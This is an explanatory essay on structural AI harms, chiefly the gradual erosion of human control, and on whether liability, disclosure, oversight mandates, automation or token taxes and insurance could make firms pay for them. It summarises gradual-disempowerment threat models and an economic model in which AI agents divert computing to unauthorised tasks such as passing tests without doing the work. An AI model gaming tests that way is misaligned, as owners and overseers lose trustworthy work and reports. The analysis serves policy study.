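# How oversight rules, liability, disclosure and insurance could make firms pay for structural AI harms

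## What are structural AI harms, and why do markets not charge for them?

Structural harms from artificial intelligence (AI) come from many organisations' combined use of AI, not from one system failing one person. A leading example is *control erosion*, in which people collectively lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as companies and public bodies each hand decisions to AI systems. Governments and courts have long had ways to make firms pay for damage they do to others, but these work best when a victim notices the damage.

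Jake Moffatt was such a victim, in a refund dispute with Air Canada. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that a passenger could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay the difference. Moffatt had a screenshot and complained. An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a simple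 script, but an AI chatbot would have left the same evidence.

Suppose instead that ten thousand firms each replace the people who approve loans, choose suppliers and screen job applicants with AI systems, and that all the systems work. Customers may get quicker answers and lower prices. There is no defect to report, and a citizen who worries about the combined effect has no evidence like Moffatt's screenshot. But many decisions are no longer made by people who could refuse, object or bargain. Together, the replacements may cause a structural harm. Moffatt suffered a *customer-visible harm*, one that the buyer or user of a product notices and can respond to by complaining, suing or leaving.

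### Harm that no single actor could have prevented

Policy discussions of AI used to sort risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division covers only the last step before the harm and misses how technology changes the situations in which people make decisions. They give the example of European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, though historians still dispute how much the timetables contributed to the war.

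Changing one agent's behaviour barely reduces a structural risk, whereas a better-behaved user or a more careful engineer could have substantially reduced the risk of misuse or an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses much the same criterion, defining structural harms as those that a change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

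The categories overlap in practice. Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their vehicle look bad beside its competitors. The criterion also makes it harder to get firms to pay, because each of the ten thousand firms can truthfully reply that the harm would have happened without it.

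*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm by who suffers them, using the example of a biased facial recognition system. A person whom the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. The people of colour who face the same treatment suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Automated decisions in courts or welfare offices can likewise weaken the rule of law for people who never deal with either.

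Smuha also explains why such harm seldom leads to a lawsuit. Those affected often do not know that an AI system played a part, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. Even if they know, the damage to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge (the threshold problem). Many will have consented in exchange for some personal benefit. The damage also tends to appear late and build up through repetition, and so many organisations contribute to it that identifying the responsible one is nearly impossible. She models her remedy on environmental law, which lets members of the public demand information and challenge decisions without proving personal harm. She grants that the comparison has limits, because an oil spill is far easier to measure than a decline in the rule of law.

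Control erosion fits both descriptions, because many actors contribute to it and everyone shares the loss. But it may not fully fit Smuha's definition of harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest, since a firm that replaces its purchasing department with software that works may have wronged nobody.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue in detail that control erosion could proceed step by step until people cannot reverse it. They begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people, to the extent that they do. People steer these systems openly when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because the systems cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and keep them tolerably content. Kulveit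 and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than the open kind, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

For the economy, they cite consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP, which has been about 60% for over a century. For the state, they point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them.

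AI could remove the need for people because it may come to substitute for human thought in nearly every task, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic. A firm that keeps people in charge of investment and supply decisions will pay more and decide more slowly than a rival that does not, so it must either copy the rival or lose business. Each choice is sensible for the manager who makes it. This can happen without any AI system malfunctioning or seeking power, and governments that compete with each other face the same pressure. As the need for people falls, their explicit influence weakens too. A strike puts little pressure on an employer that can use AI instead, and households that earn less have less influence as consumers.

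Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the decline could reinforce itself. First, where markets or governments already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those outcomes more effectively than people did. Second, when people lose influence in one system, they find it harder to keep their influence in the others, since firms that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports displaced workers from the profits of AI, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, possibly while the economy looks healthy by the usual statistics. In the worst versions, they cannot secure basic necessities.

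The evidence for this argument is uneven. The spending and wage figures show that the US economy depends on people today, but not that this dependence is falling. Oil states are a suggestive comparison, but they differ from other countries in more than their tax base. The argument relies mostly on the claim that formal powers lose their force once nobody needs the people who hold them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, takes the opposite view, that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the protection against most kinds of disempowerment is political. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is. No historical case can settle this disagreement, since every state so far has needed its people.

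*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the danger more narrowly, which makes it easier to price. People routinely delegate while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority, and the existential concern begins only when they lose those means permanently. By that standard, a firm that automates its invoicing does the public little damage if it could rehire staff next year, but the damage is greater when nobody in an industry remembers how to do the work.

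### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that their feedback loops all reinforce the danger, while real societies also produce feedback that counteracts it. People act on what they believe is coming, as depositors do when they withdraw their money from a bank they expect to fail. Workers broke machines in the Luddite revolt of 1811–1812 and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and American screenwriters made limits on AI a demand of their 2023 strike. The people AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that every society would follow the same path, given how differently the European Union, China and the United States govern technology. He uses "social singularity"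 to mean the point at which reactions to anticipated AI become strong enough to redirect AI itself.

Jedlička's criticism partly overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, answer "not necessarily" because the pressures on each system spill into the others, and say that intervention is still possible. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict, and they mostly treat it as something an AI-equipped state could suppress.

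A better reply is that AI would weaken people's power to resist. A screenwriters' strike works to the extent that studios need screenwriters, and AI would remove that need. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues more generally that as central systems exclude people, people have fewer ways to influence them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar decline in automated government. Civic protest there provides a correction that no internal mechanism can, yet officials tend to treat criticism as a challenge to their authority, and citizens may retreat into resignation or scattered acts of resistance.

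Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He can imagine gradual disempowerment continuing for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and he accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether correction would come in time, and both sides have only analogies to support their answers. It seems fair to treat gradual disempowerment as a serious risk of unknown probability rather than a forecast.

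His critique also applies to making firms pay for the harms they cause. Laws that do this are a form of corrective feedback, and public pressure is one way to get them. But public pressure depends on people noticing the harm. People already organise against mass layoffs, which are easy to see, while a change in who approves loans at ten thousand firms is harder to see.

### Why no price appears

When a decision imposes a cost on others that the decision-maker does not pay, economists call that cost an *externality*. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties its neighbours' laundry and harms their lungs, while the factory pays nothing for the damage.

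Some invented figures show how this works for control erosion. Suppose that handing one more department to AI saves a firm $100,000 a year, and that the lost influence is worth one cent a year to each of 50 million people, or $500,000 in all. The public loses five times what the firm gains. The firm goes ahead because its accounts show only the saving, and nobody objects because each person loses only a cent. Once ten thousand firms have done the same, each person loses $100 a year, though each firm is responsible for only one cent of that loss.

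Several recent works find externalities of this kind in AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces them through misinformation, discrimination and cyberattacks, where firms keep the gains while users, victims and institutions bear much of the cost. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes closer to control erosion. Its economic model treats a population's ability to check what AI produces as a public good, because everyone benefits from living among people who can catch errors and teach the next generation. Each person who lets AI do the thinking slightly reduces this shared ability. Because people compete, others' use of AI raises the standard each person has to meet, so all use it more than they would jointly choose. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) adds that low prices don't show that a market is free of harm. In its example, a firm profits by manipulating people, and the market for its goods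 can clear with cheap goods even though the loss of autonomy has no price.

A market can respond to a harm only if the harm is *legible to markets*, meaning that someone records it in a form that buyers, investors, lenders or insurers can observe and act on. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) partly checks whether investors see AI risks. Shen took 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mention both AI and risk, and sorted their recurring themes under the seven headings of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers. Shen then measured how closely each US share moved with unexpected news under each heading, and whether the more sensitive shares earned different returns.

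Only four headings had enough data to test, and only misinformation had a reliable effect on share returns. The shares most sensitive to it returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for standard risk factors. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes job losses and inequality, showed no reliable effect. The heading that covers overreliance on AI and loss of human agency was excluded because none of the themes in the news matched it.

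That last result is weak evidence of what investors think, because it depends on one newspaper's coverage and on Shen's method of matching topics. The positive result is more informative. The misinformation series peaked with news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, and Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear that policy is. If that is right, investors were responding more to regulation than to the harm. A share price can also reflect a firm's exposure to a risk without making the firm pay for adding to that risk.

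Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds this difference into an economic model. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the job. Diversion costs the firm income. As useful AI work becomes scarcer, each remaining unit earns more, which draws the agents back towards useful work because, in the model, they value profit as well as test scores. Prices therefore restrain misbehaviour that hurts the firm itself.

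Diversion also raises the probability of a loss that strikes everyone. Pinter writes this probability as q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total diversion across all firms and ξ measures how strongly the common risk responds to it. Each firm is too small to move X noticeably, so investors take q as given and ignore their own contribution to it. In the single-sector version, under conditions Pinter sets out, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off.

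In Pinter's model, agents disobey their owners. Control erosion is harder to restrain, because an AI system that replaces a loan officer and does the job well causes its owner no loss. The model's price discipline then doesn't apply, and the neglected common risk remains.

### Four instruments and three tests

A cost changes a decision only if it depends on that decision. If each firm in the invented example paid a flat licence fee of $50,000 a year, all would be poorer but would still automate the next department, because doing so would still save $100,000. A *marginal charge* rises with each further step of the harmful activity. If a firm had to pay $500,000 for every department it automated, it would stop unless the saving was larger than that, in which case the gain would exceed the harm. A tax set equal to the harm in this way is called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.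 Even a marginal charge does not always help. In a numerical example with two sectors, Pinter finds that a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises overall welfare, while a charge on the other lowers it.

Nobody knows what figure should replace the invented cent, and although Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence, such as AI's share of GDP, these are not prices. Four instruments that lawmakers and insurers already use might do some of a tax's work without one:

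- Mandated human oversight obliges an organisation to keep people who can understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system, so that it cannot save the whole cost of removing them.
- Liability rules make those who cause harm compensate those who suffer it.
- Disclosure duties make firms report how they use AI, so that investors, customers and regulators can respond.
- Insurance takes over a firm's possible losses in return for a premium, which an insurer can raise as the risk grows.

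Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory oversight, among other measures, but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Whether oversight rules, liability, disclosure or insurance can do even that for control erosion depends on whether the instrument makes the harm visible to someone who can act on it, ties a share of the harm to a particular firm, and charges that firm more for each further step.

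The Air Canada case passes all three tests. Moffatt's screenshot recorded the error, the chatbot was on the airline's own website, and every further passenger it misled could have brought another claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses the test of attribution, saying that an externality can be internalised, or brought into the decision-maker's own accounts, only if someone can trace it to an actor. Passing one test does not mean passing the others. A national count of decisions made by AI would make control erosion visible without tying it to anyone. A fixed yearly levy on every company that uses AI would reach each firm, but the firm would pay nothing more for its next step.

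## If every firm could see the harm, would firms hold back?

A national count of AI decisions might still do some good if firms that saw the harm held back. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas (2026) built a formal model of a related problem in which firms see the harm perfectly and go ahead anyway. The harm in their model is lost consumer demand. Workers displaced by AI have less to spend, and some of what they used to spend went to the firms that displaced them. Every firm knows this and knows that the others know it.

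### How the trap works

In the model, N identical firms sell in one market. Each has the same number of tasks to do and chooses what share of them, α, to hand to AI. Its choice depends on N and on three other quantities:

- The saving per task, s. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so s = w − c.
- The demand lost per task, ℓ. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in this market. So ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.
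- The friction, k. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so a firm that has already automated a share α pays kα to integrate the next task.

Customers' spending divides evenly among the firms. A firm that automates one more task therefore saves s, pays kα, and loses only ℓ/N of its own sales. The rest of the lost demand, ℓ(1 − 1/N), comes out of its rivals' sales. The firm goes on automating until the next task gains it nothing, which happens when s − ℓ/N − kα = 0. Solving for α gives

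each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If one owner controlled all N firms, that owner would count the whole loss ℓ and would stop earlier, at

joint optimum = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference between the two is

gap = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

These formulas hold when both shares are between 0 and 1. The gap is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms, so Falk and Tsoukalas expect the worst over-automation in fragmented industries rather than among dominant companies.

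The model's charts use w = 1, c = 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30, N = 7 and k = 1, values that don't describe any real industry. AI saves 0.70 per task. Each automated task destroys 0.5 × 0.70 × 1 = 0.35 of demand, and the firm that automates it bears a seventh of that loss, or 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 0.70 − 0.05 = 65% of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%.

Both owners and workers lose when automation rises from 35% to 65%. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit per task is 0.061 higher at 35% but only 0.016 higher at 65%. Workers' total income, including the income displaced workers recover, falls to about 76% of its original level in the first case and to about 55% in the second.

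Suppose one firm understands this and stops at 35% while its six rivals go to 65%. Its profit per task is 0.029 below the level with no automation, because it has lost customers because of its rivals' layoffs and given up most of the savings. If it had joined them, its profit would have been 0.016 above that level. If the six rivals all stopped at 35% instead, the seventh would gain 0.106 by going to 65%, compared with 0.061 by stopping at 35% too. Restraint costs the firm 0.045 per task in both cases, since the formula for its choice doesn't include its rivals' choices.

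The trap is harsher without friction (k = 0), when a firm automates either everything or nothing. If AI saves 0.40 per task and destroys 0.50 of demand, every firm in a market of two or more automates everything, and each earns less than if none had automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

More information would not change any of these results, because the firms already have all of it. Publishing automation statistics or legally requiring firms to report AI layoffs would change a firm's decision only if someone responded in a way that cost that firm money, such as customers switching to a competitor.

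### Six remedies

Falk and Tsoukalas check whether each of six policies changes what a firm gains from automating its next task. The table applies their formulas to the worked example.

| Policy | Setting | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining | η rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Universal basic income | any amount | 65% | 35% | 30 |
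| Profit tax | any rate below 100% | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Worker equity | workers receive half of profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Bargaining among firms | four of the seven agree | 50% (members) | 35% | 15 |
| Automation tax | 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A profit tax does not change how much a firm automates, which is the least obvious of these results. Without a tax, moving from 35% to 65% automation adds 0.045 per task to a firm's profit. A 50% profit tax takes half of that, and the firm still comes out 0.0225 ahead. In general, a firm that keeps a fraction (1 − t) of its profit makes the same choice as one that keeps all of it, because whatever maximizes the whole profit also maximizes the fraction. This holds only if the tax treats every dollar of profit alike and lets the firm deduct what it spends on automation. If a government spent the revenue on insurance for displaced workers, η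 would rise and the gap would shrink, but because of the insurance rather than the tax itself.

A universal basic income fails for a similar reason. People get the same payment whether or not they have a job, so it raises total spending by a fixed amount, and each further layoff still reduces demand by as much as before. Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher spending could attract new firms, and having more firms would widen the gap.

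Retraining partly closes the gap between how much firms automate and the joint optimum, by raising the optimum. When displaced workers recover more of their income, automation does less damage, so more of it is jointly optimal. Firms also automate slightly more, because each layoff now loses them fewer sales. Retraining therefore helps with lost spending but does little to address concerns about who makes the decisions.

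Workers who are given shares spend part of their profits in the market, which restores some of the lost demand. But most of that spending goes to rivals. Even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would still automate about 61% of tasks. A firm also wouldn't start such a scheme voluntarily, because it would get back only a few cents in sales for each dollar of profit it gave up.

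Bargaining works better in theory. A group of firms that agrees to maximise its combined profit takes into account the demand its members destroy for each other, so a group of four firms out of seven would cut back to 50%. But a firm can gain more by leaving the group. If six firms agreed to hold at 40%, the seventh would gain 0.091 per task and the members only 0.048. Cheating would also be hard to catch, because rivals can't easily observe how much of a firm's work AI does. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff doesn't address most of the problem, because the lost sales fall on other firms, which aren't part of the negotiation.

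The remaining option is a Pigouvian tax, which Falk and Tsoukalas set at ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, the part of the lost demand that falls on the firm's rivals. In the example this is 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30. The tax cuts the firm's saving per task from 0.70 to 0.40, so it stops automating at 35% of its tasks. The government doesn't need the exact figure, because the lost surplus grows with the square of the gap between actual and optimal automation. A tax of 0.15 would halve the gap and remove three quarters of the loss.

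How the government uses the revenue matters a good deal to the firms. If the government returns it to them in equal lump sums, each earns the full 0.061 per task and is better off than in the untaxed race. If it keeps the money, each firm's profit falls to 0.044 below the level with no automation, and firms have good reason to oppose the tax. Falk and Tsoukalas favour spending the revenue on displaced workers, since successful retraining would raise η and reduce the tax needed later.

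In their first abstract, Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that "only" a Pigouvian tax could eliminate the excess. The version quoted in the newsletter essay *Marx, Keynes, and AI* (Unpopular Front) omits "only". The weaker claim is correct, because a law that capped automation at 35% of tasks would produce the same outcome in this model. Falk and Tsoukalas didn't include a cap among their six policies.

### Where the model could be wrong

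The outcome depends heavily on η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If they move into better-paid jobs and η exceeds 1, ℓ turns negative and automation creates demand. With η = 1.2, firms in the example automate 71% of tasks, below the joint optimum of 80%, so the right policy is a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas think η is more likely to be below 1, because studies of earlier layoffs found large, lasting earnings losses. But they accept that new technologies have often led to better-paid work eventually.

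Current data can't settle the matter. EconoTimes reports in *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) that a Yale Budget Lab analysis of October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment. The Stanford policy institute SIEPR attributes some supposed AI layoffs to over-hiring during the pandemic or to firms freeing up cash for AI investment, though it sees some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. Falk and Tsoukalas tell researchers to look for mass layoffs together with *falling* profits, since ordinary cost-cutting should raise profits. They say that displacement isn't yet large enough for this pattern to show.

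Another weak point is the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits in the market. The economist Brian Albrecht criticised a popular essay about an AI-driven economic collapse for making a similar assumption. Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that income going to capital doesn't disappear, and that the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres are themselves demand. Falk and Tsoukalas partly answer this objection in an extension where owners do spend in the market. If owners spent half their profits there, firms in the example would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%, so most of the gap would remain.

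The extension doesn't fully answer Albrecht, because spending that leaves one market can move to another. Falk and Tsoukalas say that a single-market model understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector reduce sales in every sector. That holds only if owners and investors don't replace the lost spending somewhere. The joint optimum also leaves out what buyers gain when prices fall, because it maximises the firms' combined profit in money terms. It is safer to read the model as showing that firms automate too much for their own combined profit than as showing that automation makes society poorer.

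Models with other assumptions give mixed results. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), wages adjust until everyone has work, so AI takes over tasks without reducing the number of people employed. Falk and Tsoukalas find that falling wages narrow the gap in their model but don't close it. In Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation can raise or lower household consumption, depending on how productive it is, whether workers can move into skilled jobs and who owns the gains. His rough reading of US data puts the country near the boundary between the two.

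In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) give the reply that bears most directly on whether seeing the harm helps. They consider local services, such as law offices and design studios, that can rent AI by the job but must pay human staff in slow months as well as busy ones. They assume that a staffed firm earns more from each extra customer than an automated one, because people can customise the work, check it and answer for it. Keeping staff is therefore more profitable when demand is high, and automating is more profitable when demand is low. Widespread staffing and widespread automation can each sustain themselves. If most firms keep their staff, the wages they pay support demand, so each firm does better by keeping its own. If most automate, demand falls and each does better by automating.

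In that setting, firms with the same starting workforce may automate because they expect others to, or rebuild their teams because they expect others to do that. Credible public information about rivals' plans could therefore change what firms do, which it cannot in the layoff trap. But this may stop working as AI improves. In Banerjee and Wang's numerical illustration, keeping staff is the only stable outcome when AI needs a lot of supervision. Both outcomes are possible when AI is highly autonomous, and beyond that level firms automate whatever others do, as in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Banerjee and Wang's analysis also weakens the case for relying on a tax alone. Once a market has settled into the automated state, a tax equal to the spillover may not be enough to move it, and the government may also need to support staffed firms until enough of them have returned.

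Other critics accept that the trap exists but dispute the remedy. In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, objects that Falk and Tsoukalas found basic income changes nothing because they defined it as a constant. He argues that a secure income lets people retrain, start businesses or wait for a good job, all of which raise η. That is possible, and Falk and Tsoukalas say their result doesn't apply to every design. Santens cites a study of Alaska's yearly dividend that found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work, but this doesn't show that displaced workers recover more of their earnings. From the left, *Marx, Keynes, and AI* argues that a tax is too mild for the problem and calls for public coordination of investment instead.

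Economists have also justified automation taxes on other grounds. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that firms automate too fast when displaced workers are slow to find new work and can't borrow to cover the wait. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, justify a tax while workers remain stuck in occupations they chose before automation arrived, with the tax falling to zero as those workers retire. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, justify a tax on the basis of inequality and show that the best rate may decline even as automation spreads. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, would begin taxing AI when office and professional workers start to consider manual jobs. None of these arguments relies on a collapse in demand, so the case for some tax doesn't depend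 entirely on the layoff trap. But they differ on when to levy the tax and for how long.

### Taxes on AI use in 2026

To collect an automation tax, a government has to know how many tasks a firm has automated. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. Taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models, would be simpler. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes adding a percentage tax to the bill. The cloud company that runs the model would confirm the total to the government. If audits failed, the government would charge a rate based on average use.

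Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill along these lines in the US Congress on August 7, 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It would place an excise tax on AI tokens if AI caused mass unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the money would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The rate would start at 2% to 3% and rise automatically with unemployment, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN in *AI若致大规模失业 美议员提案向AI公司征税* (2026).

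A token tax makes firms pay more for each further use of AI, so it passes the marginal test that a profit tax fails. But the proposed rate is much lower than the ideal rate in the model. AI costs 0.30 per task in the worked example, so the ideal tax of 0.30 would double its price. If tokens were the whole cost of AI and the provider passed on the full tax, a 3% rate would cut automation from 65% to about 64%, and a 10% rate would cut it to 62%. Casar's tax would also start only after unemployment had risen, and it would tax tokens that help a nurse at the same rate as tokens that replace a clerk.

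Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September. It would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Taxes on AI and digital advertising would fund it, and the largest technology companies would pay them (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*). A firm that replaces its staff would pay more only if its AI supplier raised prices in response to the taxes.

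A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would affect η but contains no automation tax. It would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). Congress was still considering these proposals in late October (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026).

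Any such tax faces practical difficulties that the model leaves out. One country's tax could push automation abroad, as Falk and Tsoukalas warn in Business Wire's *New BU Research Reveals an AI Layoff Trap*. The token-tax proposal would charge for tokens where customers use them, which would stop firms from avoiding the tax by renting servers overseas, but not by moving the work itself. Legislators must also decide who counts as an AI actor and what counts as an AI activity, a problem that *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* treats as unresolved. A fixed rate may also turn out to be wrong. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell, whose paper TaxProf Blog presents in *Choi & Connell* (2026), argue that any fixed policy is too fragile while nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them.

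### Lost demand and lost control

Like control erosion, the layoff trap results from many firms making sensible choices. But Falk and Tsoukalas put a price on lost spending, and a tax that fully corrected for that loss might not reduce control erosion at all.

If every displaced loan officer found a better-paid job as an electrician, the demand loss would vanish and the model would imply no tax, or even a subsidy, although people would no longer be deciding who gets a loan. Generous benefits would also offset the demand loss, because displaced workers would keep spending, but the benefits would deepen the dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In the model, a monopolist automates exactly the right amount because it has no rivals to harm, yet a single company that ran a whole industry's decisions through AI might be the worst outcome for public control.

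The tax that Guerreiro and colleagues propose can end when displaced workers retire. But control erosion could become harder to reverse at that point, because those workers were the people who still knew how to do the job.

Covering control erosion would require adding a term to the tax, g, for the value of the influence the public loses when a firm hands over one more task to AI. The tax would become ℓ(1 − 1/N) + g. With g = 0.10 in the worked example, it would rise from 0.30 to 0.40 and firms would stop at 25% automation. In practice g would have to vary by task, since the public loses more influence when a court hands over its decisions than when a warehouse hands over its stock list. Spending surveys and payroll records can provide a rough value for ℓ, but no comparable records exist for g.

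## Can the erosion of human control be measured well enough to price?

To charge a firm for a harm, a government needs a quantity it can measure and multiply by a rate. The quantity can be a proxy. A fuel tax, for example, charges for metered litres, which only approximate the damage from exhaust. But someone other than the firm must be able to observe the quantity, and the firm must not be able to lower it without also lowering the harm. The government must also be able to divide the quantity among firms, or it can't charge each firm for what it adds.

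Kulveit and colleagues intend their indicators of human influence to detect disempowerment, not to charge anyone for it. They admit that many of the systems concerned have no outside reference point to measure against.

### The proposed indicators

The table lists their main indicators, with the bodies that seem best placed to collect each one.

| Indicator | Who could collect it | Does it divide among firms? |
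|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | National statistics offices | Only through a rule for crediting income to AI |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes | Companies, with auditors checking | Yes |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Banks and payment companies | Yes |
| Complexity of legislation | Parliaments or researchers | No |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Public audit offices | By public body, not by firm |
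| AI's share of widely consumed content | Online platforms and media regulators | Partly, by publisher |
| Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | Survey researchers and AI providers | Partly, by provider |

National accounts divide income between labour and capital. Kulveit and colleagues want AI to count as a third category, which would require a rule for deciding how much income AI earned. Suppose a law firm takes in $1 million for contracts that an AI system drafts and a partner corrects and signs, and pays $20,000 for the AI. AI's share could be the $20,000, the salaries of the junior lawyers whom the firm no longer employs, or most of the million. The AI bill is the easiest of these to observe, but it can fall while the firm's dependence on AI grows. If the price of AI halves and the firm gives it 50% more work, the bill falls by a quarter.

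*The Agentic Economy* (2026) gathers existing public statistics, including figures on AI investment, the share of firms that use AI, robots and the energy used for computing. It doesn't estimate AI's effect on GDP. A government can use these figures to see how fast AI is spreading, but not which decisions firms let it make.

The share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI measures control erosion much more directly, but it is also much easier to game. A company would have to define what counts as a decision, which decisions are major, and when AI "mainly" makes one. If an AI system ranks forty suppliers and a manager approves the top one in ten seconds, the company can record a human decision. It can also split one large purchase into fifty small ones so that none counts as major.

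Unsupervised spending looks most like a tax base, because it is measured in dollars, can be traced to a particular firm and leaves bank records. But a manager could approve a $1 million monthly budget in advance and call everything within it supervised. The measure would also miss decisions that involve no payment, such as rejecting a loan applicant.

The political and cultural indicators are better suited to a public warning system than to charging firms. Anyone can measure the complexity of a country's laws, but it grows for many reasons, and no firm is responsible for a definite share of the increase. Researchers can study cultural influence more directly in conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* found chatbots writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. In user feedback data, potentially disempowering conversations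 became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. But the study measured effects on individuals, and a society could lose collective control even if each person's chats were harmless.

### What the usage data show

The most detailed data on delegation come from Anthropic, which studies how people use its Claude models by having Claude sort samples of conversations into two groups. In "automation", the user hands over a task, such as a translation, with little further input. In "augmentation", the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback.

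In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified 45% of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai as automation and 52% as augmentation. The share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and took the result rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found automation in 77% of business uses through its programming interface (API), which lets a company's software call Claude directly, compared with about 50% on the Claude.ai website.

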